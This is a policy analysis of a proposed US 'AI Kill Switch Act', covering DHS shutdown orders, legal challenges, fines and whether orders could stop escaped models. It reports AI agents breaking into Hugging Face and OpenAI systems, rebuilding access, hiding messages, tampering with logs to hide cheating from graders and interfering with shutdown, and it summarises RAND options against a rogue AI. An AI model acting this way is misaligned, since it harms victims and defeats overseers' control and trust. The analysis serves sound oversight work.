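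A company that runs a model on its own servers can already turn it off, and so can an attacker who takes over enough of those servers. The bill would not create that vulnerability, because it would require companies to organise and maintain a shutdown ability they already have.

The objection is partly right, because putting shutdown under a single control would create a security risk. At present, an attacker trying to take a model offline everywhere might have to break into several regions' and partners' systems separately. A control that reached all of them would be more useful in an emergency, but it would also be a more valuable target. A disgruntled engineer could misuse it, or a criminal could threaten to use it unless the company paid. An impostor could also send a forged DHS order to staff who were under pressure to comply quickly.

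A model might interfere with the shutdown controls too. The Washington Examiner piece opens with a rogue AI that has changed its servers' passwords and locked out the people trying to stop it. The scenario is not purely fictional, since the agents in OpenAI's July incident gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. This risk is a reason to keep the shutdown controls on separate systems, with credentials the model cannot reach. A company without such controls would be in a worse position if its model locked it out.

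Automatic triggers need particular care. O'Brien and colleagues suggest them for failures too fast for people to respond to. But an automatic defence made an outage at OpenAI worse on 23 July (OpenAI 2026). A maintenance error at an infrastructure provider had cut off traffic to one region, and OpenAI's engineers began moving requests elsewhere. Service had started to recover when the provider's automatic protection against traffic floods came on in other regions and dropped more traffic. Full recovery took another three hours.

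CyberScoop also predicts that foreign governments will avoid American AI if its makers must keep a remote kill switch, and that the bill will reinforce European fears that the US could shut down the models they use. Those fears are reasonable, but foreign buyers have reason to worry whether or not the bill passes, because the order against Fable 5 had already cut off foreign customers without it.

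Well-known precautions would reduce the remaining risks. A company could require two people to approve a full shutdown while letting one person suspend an account. It could also check every government order through a separate channel, and practise restoring service as well as stopping it. The bill doesn't require these precautions, but DHS could include them in its binding rule, or CISA could recommend them in the voluntary shutdown standards that the bill would require it to publish.

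Those standards are due 180 days after enactment, three months after the binding rule is due. Unless the rule gave companies more time to comply, they might have to build their controls before seeing the government's advice on how to build them safely. DHS could avoid this by publishing the standards early. It could also make the parts that worked compulsory when it renewed the rule a year later.

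## How an order would be issued, enforced and challenged

Suppose Congress has passed the AI Kill Switch Act, DHS has issued its first rules, and a large AI company sells an agent that does office work. On Tuesday 1 June 2027, the company's engineers discover that copies of the agent have disabled a monitoring tool and used stolen passwords to enter a payroll firm's systems. The testing exclusion would not apply, because the copies were working for paying customers. Subverting a monitoring mechanism is one of the bill's examples of loss of control.

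### The company's report

The company would have to report the incident to DHS by 16 June, 15 days after becoming aware of it. *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Faegre Drinker, mistakenly describes the report as due after a company uses one of its shutdown controls. Under that reading, a company that did nothing about a dangerous model would never have to report it.

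A 15-day reporting deadline is still slow. OpenAI's investigators found the Hugging Face credentials on 20 July 2026, and the company announced the break-in the next day. If the bill had been in force and had covered the break-in, the deadline, counted from 20 July, would have been 4 August, two weeks after the public announcement.

DHS could issue an order before receiving the report, but it would have to learn of the incident from someone else, most likely the victim. Hugging Face told law enforcement and disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI found the credentials. But Hugging Face did not know whose model had attacked it, and the Secretary could give an order only to "the covered entity at issue", so DHS would first have had to identify the company. The bill would let DHS subpoena documents and take testimony under oath, so it could have asked each large developer whether its agents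 had contacted Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI would have had to search its logs to answer.

Companies can also tell CISA about security problems voluntarily. Faegre Drinker notes that the 2015 liability protections for such sharing were due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress acted. The bill contains no such protection for incident reports, and it does not stop a victim who sues from demanding a copy. A cautious company would therefore probably take all 15 days and have its lawyers write the report. Congress could require a short notice within a day and the full report later. DHS might try to do the same by rule, though companies would argue that Congress had already chosen 15 days.

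### The Secretary's decision

In the example, the payroll firm calls CISA on 2 June. Before issuing an order, the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through CISA's Director, would have to determine that a covered incident had occurred. The Secretary would also have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the US intelligence agencies. Neither could veto the order, so Homeland Security could go ahead even if Commerce objected that a shutdown would cripple an important American company.

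The bill does not specify how certain the Secretary must be, and it does not require written findings. The company also gets no chance to respond before the order takes effect.

The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) describes a 2018 law on government purchasing that has stricter safeguards than the AI Kill Switch Act. Before an agency excludes a supplier as a security risk, its head must determine in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". The supplier must also get notice and a chance to respond, unless an urgent national security interest requires immediate action. A company excluded under that law loses government business, whereas a company under an AI Kill Switch Act order could lose every customer of the model. Yet the Act's only comparable safeguard is that the action must be proportionate.

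The Secretary could issue an order the day after the bill became law, without waiting for DHS's rules, because the statute itself grants the emergency power and includes default definitions of who is covered. The rules would create the duties to maintain shutdown controls and report incidents, so an early order could go to a company that had not yet built the controls.

### What the company would have to do

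At noon on Thursday 3 June, the Secretary orders the company to stop inference of the model behind the agent. The company would also have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry, the records the company's systems keep of what the model did. Investigators need the telemetry to see what happened and the weights to re-run the model from points in the record, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.

The company would have to tell operators and users about the order, as far as practicable, and explain how it might affect them. It would then have to confirm to the Secretary that it had carried out the order. The higher fine applies to any violation of the subsection that contains both the order and these duties. A company that switched its model off within minutes but did not tell its users could, in principle, face the same maximum fine as one that refused to switch it off.

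Once the company confirmed that it had complied, DHS would have to verify this through an audit, telemetry, an on-site inspection or another forensic review. The bill sets no deadline for that check. If the company never confirmed, the check would not be triggered, and DHS would have to rely on its general power to investigate. That power includes subpoenas for documents and testimony, which do not clearly give DHS access to the model.

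The Secretary would also have to send Congress a report naming the company and describing the finding and each action ordered. The bill sets no deadline for the report either, so one sent a year later would comply. The report would not have to explain why the action was proportionate, how it affected users or what the audit found.

### The timetable for a challenge

The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to decide, and silence would count as a refusal. Within 60 days of the order, the company could also challenge it in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears many cases against federal agencies.

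Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon gives an idea of how long the court might take. In early 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth excluded the company from the department's supply chain after it refused to let Claude be used for mass domestic surveillance or lethal autonomous warfare. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic petitioned the D.C. Circuit on 9 March and asked it two days later to suspend the exclusion. The court refused on 8 April but agreed to speed up the case. It heard arguments on 19 May and ruled for the government on 25 September, 200 days after the petition.

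Here is the example at the same pace:

| Date in 2027 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 June | The company learns of the incident |
| 2 June | The payroll firm tells CISA |
| 3 June, noon | The Secretary orders the company to stop inference |
| 5 June, noon | Last moment to ask for reconsideration, which the company does |
| 10 June | Last day for the Secretary's answer; silence is a refusal |
| 11 June | The company petitions the D.C. Circuit and asks it to pause the order |
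| 16 June | The company's incident report is due |
| About 11 July | The court rules on the pause |
| 2 August | Last day on which the company could have petitioned the court |
| About 28 December | The court rules on the order itself |
| No date set | The order ends; Congress gets its report |

The company would have to contest the Secretary's finding 11 days before its own account of the incident was due, and probably before it understood what had happened. OpenAI took five weeks after finding the credentials to publish its full report. The Secretary could let the five days pass without giving reasons.

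The bill does not require a company to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order before going to court, and some companies would do better to go straight to court. The D.C. Circuit has often declined to hear a challenge while the same party was still asking the agency to reconsider, so a petition to DHS could delay a company's court challenge by up to a week.

Only the company that received the order could use this route. A hospital that depended on the model might sue in an ordinary federal court, as Legion LegalTech did over the export controls in June. The government would probably reply that Congress meant all challenges to go to the D.C. Circuit. Unlike the 2018 purchasing law, the AI Kill Switch Act does not expressly bar other lawsuits, which would help the hospital.

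### Whether a court could pause the order

A court could probably pause an order while reviewing it, as federal appeals courts generally can with agency orders. Under the bill, a petition to the Secretary does not pause an order, but the bill has no such rule for a petition to the court. In Anthropic's case, the government suggested that the review clause in the 2018 law took away the court's power to grant a pause. The judges refused the pause for other reasons and did not decide that question.

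Their order of 8 April sets out the usual test for a pause. A company has to make a strong showing that it is likely to win, and show that it will suffer irreparable harm without a pause. The court then weighs the public interest and the harm to the government, treating them as one question when the government is the opponent.

The D.C. Circuit accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, because the company could not recover its financial losses even if it won. But the judges considered that risk "relatively contained", since it was financial and limited to one company. They gave more weight to the problem of a court telling the military how to obtain AI during a conflict. They did not decide which side was likely to win the case.

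A company under a shutdown order would have a stronger argument about harm than Anthropic had. The Pentagon's exclusion left most of Anthropic's customers free to use Claude, while a shutdown would take a model away from everyone. Because the bill offers no compensation, the company's lost sales would be irreparable on the court's reasoning. Disruption to hospitals and banks would also count as part of the public interest.

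The government would also have a stronger case if the model's agents had recently been inside someone else's systems. Few judges would want to turn such a model back on based on a few days' worth of legal papers. A court would be more likely to pause the order if the Secretary had shut down a whole model over a fault in one capability, or if the company could show it had since fixed the problem.

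The company's best arguments against the order itself would be about what the bill means, such as whether the agents were still in "structured testing" or whether their goal was unintended. Judges would decide those questions themselves but defer more to DHS on questions of fact and danger. In April, the D.C. Circuit said it does "not lightly override" the Pentagon's national security judgments.

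### No end date

An order would last until the Secretary lifted it, and the bill sets no test for when to lift one. Suppose the engineers in the example fix the fault on 20 June. The company's deadline for asking the Secretary to reconsider passed on 5 June. It could still write to DHS, but the bill would not oblige DHS to reply. If the company had not gone to court by 2 August, it could only argue that DHS was unreasonably delaying a decision, and a judge who agreed might only tell DHS to decide.

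The company would therefore have to negotiate, as Anthropic did in June. Lutnick lifted the controls on Fable 5 after 18 days, once Anthropic had made commitments that went beyond fixing the jailbreak. A Secretary of Homeland Security could ask for similar concessions, and a company losing money every day would find them hard to refuse.

Federal surface mining law deals with this better. Since 1977, inspectors have been able to close a mine immediately if it puts the public in imminent danger, but the closure lapses after 30 days unless the government holds a hearing. Congress could make a shutdown order lapse after two weeks unless the Secretary explained in writing why the danger remained. Congress could also let the company apply to have the order lifted whenever it had new evidence.

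### Fines, subpoenas and lawsuits

The text before the U.S. House of Representatives allows a fine of up to $2 million for each day a company violates the law, or $20 million a day if it violates the subsection on orders. DHS would have to give the company reasonable notice and an opportunity for a hearing before fining it, but the company would not get a hearing before it had to shut down its model.

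A company at the bill's revenue threshold earns $500 million a year from its covered technology, or about $1.37 million a day. The fine for defying an order for one day could exceed 14 days of that revenue. Even the lower maximum fine exceeds one day's revenue.

The same fine would deter OpenAI much less. Its annualised revenue of $50 billion is about $137 million a day, and the maximum fine would be around 15% of that. If an order stopped all of a company's sales, the fine would exceed the lost revenue only if the company earned less than $7.3 billion a year. The two companies that the bill most obviously covers could therefore lose less money by defying a complete shutdown than by obeying it, counting only the fine and lost sales. Setting the fine as a percentage of revenue would avoid this problem.

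A lawsuit is a more serious threat to a rich company. The Secretary could refer a violation, or one "about to occur", to the Attorney General, who could ask a district court for "appropriate relief". A judge could order the company to comply and, if it refused, hold it in contempt and keep raising the fines until it gave in. A judge could also act faster than DHS could complete a hearing.

In setting a fine, the Secretary would have to consider how serious the violation was, how long it lasted, how much the company was to blame, and whether it had broken the law before. Good-faith efforts to comply and voluntary disclosure could reduce the fine. The Secretary could also consider anything else that "justice may require", which could include unlisted factors such as the company's size and what it gained by disobeying.

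Companies would also have 30 days to correct some violations without penalty. The exemption sensibly covers "de minimis" (trivial) violations, but it also covers "a technical defect that results in a violation". If a software bug disabled a shutdown control and the company fixed it 29 days later, the company could argue that it had never violated the order. If the argument succeeded, the company would avoid up to $580 million in fines, even though the model had kept running. DHS would answer that "technical defect" means something like a paperwork error. Congress could prevent this dispute by excluding emergency orders from the exemption.

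Much of this could happen out of public view. Nonpublic information that a company submitted under the bill would be exempt from federal, state, local and tribal freedom-of-information laws. The exemption would protect trade secrets and details that could help attackers, but it would also keep most incident reports from researchers and the press. An order against a popular model would become public because the company would have to tell its users, but outsiders might never learn about a report that DHS decided not to act on.

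### The right to a jury

The fines could conflict with the Seventh Amendment, which preserves the right to a jury in many civil cases. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not impose fines for securities fraud through in-house proceedings.

The court clarified the rule on 4 June 2026, when it upheld fines that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had issued against mobile phone companies. AT&T's fine was about $57 million, an amount that penalties for defying a DHS order could reach in three days. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that the court upheld the FCC's fines because they are not binding at first. A company can refuse to pay, and the government must then prove its case from the beginning before a jury. Meanwhile, the fine accrues no interest, and the FCC cannot hold it against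 the company in other proceedings.

The AI Kill Switch Act has none of these features. It lets the Secretary "assess" a fine without specifying whether the company must pay before a trial, and its clause on court review covers orders but not fines. A court might uphold the provision by requiring the Attorney General to sue for the money in a jury trial. DHS could also argue that no jury is necessary, because defying a shutdown order is unlike the claims that courts traditionally heard. The Supreme Court has accepted that argument for some regulatory fines, though in *Jarkesy* it warned that the exception must be applied with care. Congress could avoid the dispute by copying the FCC's procedure.

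### Due process

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking liberty or property without due process, and a company would object that it had lost its main product before anyone heard its side. The government's best answer is *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), in which the Supreme Court upheld immediate closure orders under the surface-mining law because the danger was urgent and mine owners could get a prompt review afterwards. The D.C. Circuit took a similar view of the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic, holding that the department had given prompt notice and reasons, followed by a fair chance to respond.

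That answer depends on an emergency. In August, the Northern District of California reached the opposite result in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), which concerned the same dispute under a different purchasing law. The judge held that Anthropic should have had a hearing first because the government had not shown that the matter was urgent.

The AI Kill Switch Act calls its power an "emergency authority" but requires only that an incident has occurred. DHS could therefore issue an order months after an agent had changed its own settings, even though there had been plenty of time for a hearing. Such an order would be much more vulnerable to a court challenge than one against agents that were still breaking into computers. A refusal made by not responding would also be more vulnerable, because the D.C. Circuit relied partly on the reasons the Pentagon had given.

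The D.C. Circuit's decision may not last. Two of the three judges supported it, and on 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018.

Companies could also argue that the law is too vague to obey. This argument is weak against a fine for defying an order, because the order would specify what the company had to do. It is stronger against a fine for failing to report, because the company would have to judge for itself whether an agent had pursued an unintended "goal", and would risk a fine of $2 million a day.

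### Compensation

A company at the revenue threshold would lose about $41 million in sales if an order kept its only covered model offline for 30 days. The bill provides no compensation for that loss, even if the order turned out to be a mistake. A court that found the order unlawful would normally cancel it without awarding damages.

The company could instead claim that the government had taken its property and owed it the "just compensation" that the Fifth Amendment requires. Past cases favour the government. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), the Supreme Court let Virginia order owners to cut down red cedars that carried an apple-tree disease, without paying them for the trees' value. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), it held that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. A shutdown would probably be shorter, and the company would keep its weights.

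A company's claim for compensation would be stronger if DHS had blamed the wrong model, or had kept one offline long after the company fixed it. Courts usually weigh the economic damage, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action, and such a company could do well on all three. The lawsuit could still take years. Congress could provide for payment when a court finds that an order had no factual basis, although the risk of owing billions of dollars might make officials hesitate in a real emergency.

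### Free speech

People use AI models to write, argue and find information, so a shutdown would affect their speech whether or not a model's answers count as the company's own speech. The government's best precedent is *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), where the Supreme Court let New York close a bookshop because prostitution was taking place there. The closure also stopped book sales, but the state was responding to conduct unrelated to the books' content. An order to stop a model that had broken into a payroll firm would be similar.

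That reasoning works less well for narrower orders. If DHS told a company to block every question about a certain kind of virus, it would be restricting speech by subject, and courts are much more suspicious of that. An order that stopped a model from running commands would be easier to defend than one that stopped it from discussing them, even though both would be milder than the full shutdown that *Arcara* seems to support.

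An official could also use an order to punish a company for its opinions. The Cato Institute (2026) warned that government vetting of new models would invite politicised decisions. The AI Kill Switch Act at least requires an incident to justify an order, but minor incidents would be common enough to provide a pretext.

The two courts that ruled on Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon disagreed about whether the government had retaliated against the company. The D.C. Circuit concluded that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, not for favouring more AI regulation. The Californian judge concluded that the government wanted to make a public example of a critic. She pointed out that its whole justification was a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions Anthropic was challenging. If the bill required written findings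 before an order took effect, DHS could not justify the order afterwards in the same way.

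## Whether an order would stop a model that has escaped

An order under the AI Kill Switch Act would go to a company, so it could stop a model only on machines that company controls. How much that achieves depends on what "escaped" means. The model may have broken its rules without leaving its developer's servers, or it may be running there while its agents act in someone else's systems. A copy of its weights may be running on other machines. The model may also be outside the control of any company the bill covers, because anyone can download it or its maker is abroad.

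### A model on its developer's own servers

An order would work here if it stopped the model itself. When agents knocked its package service offline in early July 2026, OpenAI at first only revoked their credentials and blocked the paths they had exploited. It then restarted its tests, and by the next day the agents had reached the internet again by another route. The fixes had closed specific holes, but OpenAI had left the model running, and it was good at finding new ones.

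After 20 July OpenAI went much further. It blocked ExploitGym from running at all, moved the saved versions of the model family into restricted storage and removed the copies that researchers had been using. It also stopped models derived from the prototype. This was sensible because agents had sometimes improvised ways to communicate during the prototype's training, and the training had reinforced the behaviour. A new copy or a related model could therefore start with the same tendencies, and an order that named only one version might not cover the others.

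In experiments, some models have interfered with attempts to shut them down. A company can't rely on a model to cooperate, so it has another reason to keep shutdown controls on systems the model can't alter. OpenAI kept logs this way in its tests. Some models tried to erase or tamper with their message logs to hide cheating from automated graders, but none of the attempts OpenAI observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors actually read.

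Other systems were less well protected. On 19 July, agents with administrator rights over a research cluster also obtained access tokens for the service that stores OpenAI's passwords and keys. If a shutdown control had depended on those keys, the agents might have been able to disable it.

### Agents in somebody else's systems

An agent works in a loop in which the model reads the result of the last command and chooses the next one, and ordinary software carries it out. During the break-in at Hugging Face, the model ran on OpenAI's machines, while the commands ran on Hugging Face's servers and on a testing application that the agents had hijacked at Modal, a cloud company. Stopping inference at OpenAI would have broken the loop in both places at once.

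Programs that the agents had already installed could have kept running even if the model had been stopped. One of them, on Hugging Face's servers, checked a public dataset every five seconds for new commands. No agent could then have written new commands, but the program would have kept checking until somebody removed it.

Hugging Face had to fight the agents on its own systems. They rebuilt their access whenever its staff closed one path, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*, and spent about two and a half days inside. The last attacker action that Hugging Face found was on 13 July, a week before OpenAI stopped the tests, so stopping the model at its source came too late to help Hugging Face. Stopping it on 11 July could have helped, but only if somebody had known which company to call.

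Three days after the attack ended, Hugging Face still could not tell whether the agents that attacked it ran on a hosted model with its safeguards broken or on an open-weight model with none. A shutdown order could have stopped a hosted model but would have been useless against an open-weight one. The name of OpenAI's package server turned up in Hugging Face's investigation, but the companies did not make the connection until 20 July.

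This problem would be worse in an attack on many countries. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played the president's senior national security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. It was key to work out who was responsible, because the international response would depend on it. Schneier thinks there would have been an international crisis if the model inside Hugging Face had come from a Chinese company. For four days after Hugging Face's disclosure, nobody could have ruled out that it had come from one.

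### What remains after the model stops

Switching off a model does not recover what its agents have stolen. In July the agents encrypted a private archive of test material, split it into five parts and uploaded them to a public Hugging Face dataset. They also put copies of production credentials where other agents could download them. A stolen credential works for anyone who has it until its owner revokes it. Hugging Face revoked the stolen credentials it knew about, began replacing others as a precaution and advised its users to replace theirs.

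Finding the programs the agents left behind took more work. Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies, according to Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face*. The agents had scattered code from hacking exercises across its systems, and staff struggled to tell it from real rootkits (programs that hide an intruder's presence), so they rebuilt any machine they were unsure about.

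In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders also removed 22 administrator accounts created by the agents and disabled 311 repositories the agents had used for messages. The agents had also replaced a trusted software package in OpenAI's storage with one of their own. A test machine that later requested the trusted package would have run the agents' code automatically, even if the model that wrote it was no longer running. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine had done so.

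On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model found keys and code left over from the earlier activity and used them to regain administrator access to the package service. If DHS had already ordered OpenAI to stop the first model, the second could still have found and used them.

The bill would help only a little with the cleanup. Under the House text, a company would have to preserve records that a victim could use to work out what to repair. But the company would have to notify only each "operator or user" of the model, and the owner of a system that the agents broke into may be neither. Congress could fix this by requiring the developer to send each victim a list of the affected machines and stolen credentials within a day or two.

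### A copy of the weights on other machines

Suppose the agents with administrator access at OpenAI had copied their model's weights to rented machines elsewhere. The copy would have kept running even if OpenAI had shut down every server it owned. An order to OpenAI would still have had some value, because investigators could have used the preserved weights to study an identical model.

The best time to act is before the weights leave. Under the bill, a model's unauthorised access to its own weights is a covered incident, so the Secretary could act before a copy appeared elsewhere. But there might be very little time. If the weights took up two terabytes and the agents could send one gigabit per second, the transfer would take about four and a half hours. The developer's own limits on outgoing data would be far more likely to stop the transfer than an order from the Secretary.

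Once a copy was running, the owners of the machines would be best placed to stop it. A frontier model needs a lot of specialised hardware, so the copy would probably be in a data centre whose operator could disconnect it once it was found. But the Secretary could give orders only to "the covered entity at issue". A small hosting company would not be a covered entity. A large cloud company might be one because of the models it sells, but it could argue that another developer's stolen model did not put it "at issue". Officials would have to ask for the host's cooperation or use another law, and if the machines were abroad, they would need help from another government.

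The copy might also make further copies. Vermeer (2025) examines an extreme version of this in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, written for the research organisation RAND. In this scenario, a rogue AI has spread around the world, or is about to, and is an imminent threat to the US government or to people everywhere. Vermeer considers what the United States could do alone, at short notice and with global effect.

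One option is to detonate nuclear weapons in or near space, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. A strong pulse from one weapon would cover only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 detonations, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. Many computers might still survive, because a metal-sided building without windows reduces the pulse tenfold and large data centres may be especially well shielded. The pulses could also badly damage the power grid, which might hurt the people fighting the AI more than the AI. Other nuclear powers could mistake the detonations for a first strike and retaliate.

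Shutting down the internet would be less violent, but it might not work either. Vermeer considers three ways to do it:

- The government could disable the root servers of the domain name system, which translates names such as website addresses into the numbers that computers use. Nine of the 12 organisations that run them have their headquarters in the United States. Stored copies of the directory would keep many lookups working for about a day, however, and a capable AI could use the numbers directly.
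- The largest network operators could stop announcing the routes that carry traffic between networks. The government would need control of nearly all of them at once, and most are probably based abroad.
- Teams could disconnect the physical links. The world has more than 1,500 internet exchange points and 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 biggest exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private links would remain.

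All three would at best contain the AI. People would still have to find and remove it, and coordinate that work without the internet. The same outage would disrupt banks, emergency services and industrial control systems.

The last option is to use other AI systems. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves from machine to machine and use up the computing power the rogue AI needed. A "hunter/killer" AI would look for the rogue AI and delete it. Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other options, but they are highly speculative. Tight human control might leave a hunter/killer too weak to win, but giving it enough independence to win might let it get out of control too. Its makers could give it whole data centres, which would be an advantage over a rogue AI that had to steal its computing power.

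Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable or effective against an AI that has spread worldwide, so governments should above all prevent such a crisis, and should plan and coordinate their responses in advance.

Despite these findings, officials might still be able to stop a single stolen copy. Vermeer deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, and says they would probably be better whenever officials can identify specific targets. The bill also omits them because it focuses on the developer. To let DHS act before a copy spread, Congress could allow the Secretary to send an emergency order to whoever was running the machines.

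### Open-weight and foreign models

An open-weight model can be in thousands of places before anything goes wrong. Its developer could close its own hosted service and take down the download page, but could not reach copies that other people already had. Rep. Ted Lieu said on 6 August that the bill as written would not affect such models (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). He called them "a difficult problem" because people can change a model however they want once it is on the internet, but he did not rule out adding them to an alert system later. His statement is slightly too broad, since the bill could cover a large enough hosting company, though only for its own copies.

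Many of these models are Chinese, and American companies are using them. Two House committee chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, have been investigating the practice since April (House Committee on Homeland Security, *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks*, 2026). They began with Airbnb and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. A letter from the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) says that Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen model in customer service, and that Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, had publicly called Qwen "fast and cheap".

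In July the chairmen also wrote to the delivery company DoorDash. They acknowledged that large technology firms and startups may choose Chinese models because they are capable, cheaper and more customisable (House Select Committee on China, *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI*, 2026). Slashdot notes that some government departments have banned Chinese models, but US companies can use them.

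A business that runs a downloaded model on its own machines can switch off its own copy. The bill would not require the business to have a tested way of doing so, because it uses the model without selling access to it. DHS also could not order the business to act if the model turned out to have a dangerous fault. It could only publish a warning, which some businesses running the model might not see.

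Even a complete ban on Chinese models would mainly affect companies that obey the law. A criminal could keep a downloaded copy and use it from another country. Defenders would also lose access to these models. Hugging Face used one of them, GLM-5.2, to analyse the July attack, and now advises other companies to have a model they can run themselves ready before an attack.

A Chinese company could also keep its weights private and run its model from servers in China. The bill's definitions do not exclude foreign companies, so the Secretary could send such a company an order if it met the financial tests. DHS could do little to enforce the order unless the company had property or business in the United States. If the company refused, the US government could try to block traffic from its servers or press the Chinese government to intervene, though the bill provides for neither.

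### The worst cases and the current ones

Some people think the bill would fail when it was needed most. In an article for FindLaw, the legal writer Kit Yona doubts that anyone could shut down an uncontrollable system that had already escaped. This is a fair criticism of the bill's title, which suggests a switch that works on any AI. If a capable model were copying itself between data centres around the world, an order to its developer would achieve almost nothing.

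Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill this year because "advanced closed-weight models" are already breaking into other companies. The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic involved such models. They attacked real organisations, but their weights stayed private, so each developer could still switch its model off. Critics can reasonably say that the bill should do more about stolen copies, but the government should still have a way to stop the kind of attack that agents carried out in July.

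Lieu's argument may soon weaken. Garbarino has called it "highly alarming" that, according to recent reports, a Chinese open-weight model can match leading American ones at some hacking-related tasks. OpenAI expects criminals and other attackers to copy the methods its agents used, and calls deliberate attacks by groups of agents a credible near-term threat to businesses. If the attackers' agents ran on a downloaded model, DHS would have no developer to call. The victim would have to notice the intruders, shut them out and rebuild whatever it could no longer trust, as Hugging Face did in July.

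## Whether Homeland Security should hold the power

An emergency order could work on a model that stays on its developer's servers. The developer can already switch off such a model, so the power matters most when the developer decides to leave it running and the Secretary of Homeland Security disagrees.

### Why a company might wait too long

A company that switches off its best-selling model loses the revenue, while much of the harm from leaving it on falls on other people. Suppose a model earns $100 million a day, and engineers find a fault that will take a day to fix and has a 5% chance of causing $10 billion of damage to outsiders in that time. The expected damage is $500 million, so a one-day shutdown is worthwhile unless the company and its customers would together lose more than that. But if lawsuits would recover only a tenth of the damage, the company's own expected loss from leaving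 the model on is $50 million, half of what the shutdown would cost it.

Competition gives each company a further reason to delay a shutdown, because customers who move to a rival during it may not come back. This is true even if all the companies would prefer that everyone stopped.

This summer's incidents give the argument only modest support. Lawmakers cite OpenAI's case as evidence that safety planning cannot rely on voluntary commitments alone, according to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*. But OpenAI's prototype brought in no revenue, and the company left it running in June because staff misjudged an alert. Anthropic's alleged refusal to withdraw Fable 5 is closer to a company protecting its income, but the jailbreak may have been too minor to justify a withdrawal.

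A single authority could also help when several companies have the same problem. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all had models reach the internet through misconfigured tests at Irregular, and Anthropic searched its records only after OpenAI's public announcement. An agency that received the first report could have warned the others. But the bill before the U.S. House does not require DHS to pass on such warnings, and DHS could not make a second company act on a shared fault until that company had its own incident.

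Accountability is another argument for giving the power to Homeland Security rather than leaving it to AI companies. Switching off a model that hospitals and banks rely on affects people who have no say in how an AI company is run. Lieu wants the federal government to have "the clear authority and process" to shut down rogue models, as quoted in his office's *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue*. Congress can summon the Homeland Security Secretary and cut the department's budget, but it has much less control over a chief executive.

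### Why officials might get it wrong

Officials have different incentives, which could make them act too readily. People would blame the Secretary for leaving a model running if it crippled a port. A mistaken shutdown would spread its costs over thousands of customers, and nobody could prove that the model would have been harmless. The government would also not have to compensate anyone.

Political pressure could also make officials too slow to act. A Secretary might hesitate to shut down the main product of one of the country's most valuable companies, especially if its chief executive was close to the president.

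The bill gives the Secretary wide discretion, which makes political pressure more dangerous because an official can give in to it without clearly breaking the law. After the same incident, one Secretary might decide that suspending a single account is proportionate, while another might shut down the whole model.

### CISA's staff and leadership

The Secretary, currently Markwayne Mullin, would have to act through CISA's Director. The agency had gone nearly 22 months without a permanent director when President Trump nominated Michael LoSapio in November 2026, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *Trump nominates Palantir security chief Michael LoSapio to lead CISA*. LoSapio gave only general answers at his confirmation hearing about how he would restore the agency after two years of cuts, Geller (2026) reports in *Trump’s CISA director pick ducks questions about budget, staffing, priorities*.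 He also denied that the US Capitol was attacked on 6 January 2021. Senators Ron Wyden, a Democrat, and Thom Tillis, a Republican, then planned to hold up his nomination, DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Wyden, Tillis plan holds on Trump’s CISA nominee after Jan. 6 remarks*.

CISA has lost roughly a third of its workforce since the beginning of 2025, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). Its chief AI officer left in 2025, and the agency had not replaced her by May 2026. One industry source described CISA's part in the government's response to models like Anthropic's Mythos as "at the table, not in the game". Other agencies got early access to Mythos, but CISA did not.

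CISA has started to rebuild. By September it had about 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*. But the White House's budget request for fiscal year 2027 would eliminate 867 positions, leaving 2,865, and cut funding by $386 million, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Some press reports put the cut at about $700 million, but that figure leaves out internal transfers and other adjustments. CISA's total budget would be $2.49 billion, AFCEA reports.

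The National Infrastructure Simulation and Analysis Center, which studies how risks spread from one industry to another, would lose $18.5 million, most of its budget, under one of the smaller proposed cuts. DHS would need that kind of analysis to estimate how switching off a model would affect hospitals, banks and power companies.

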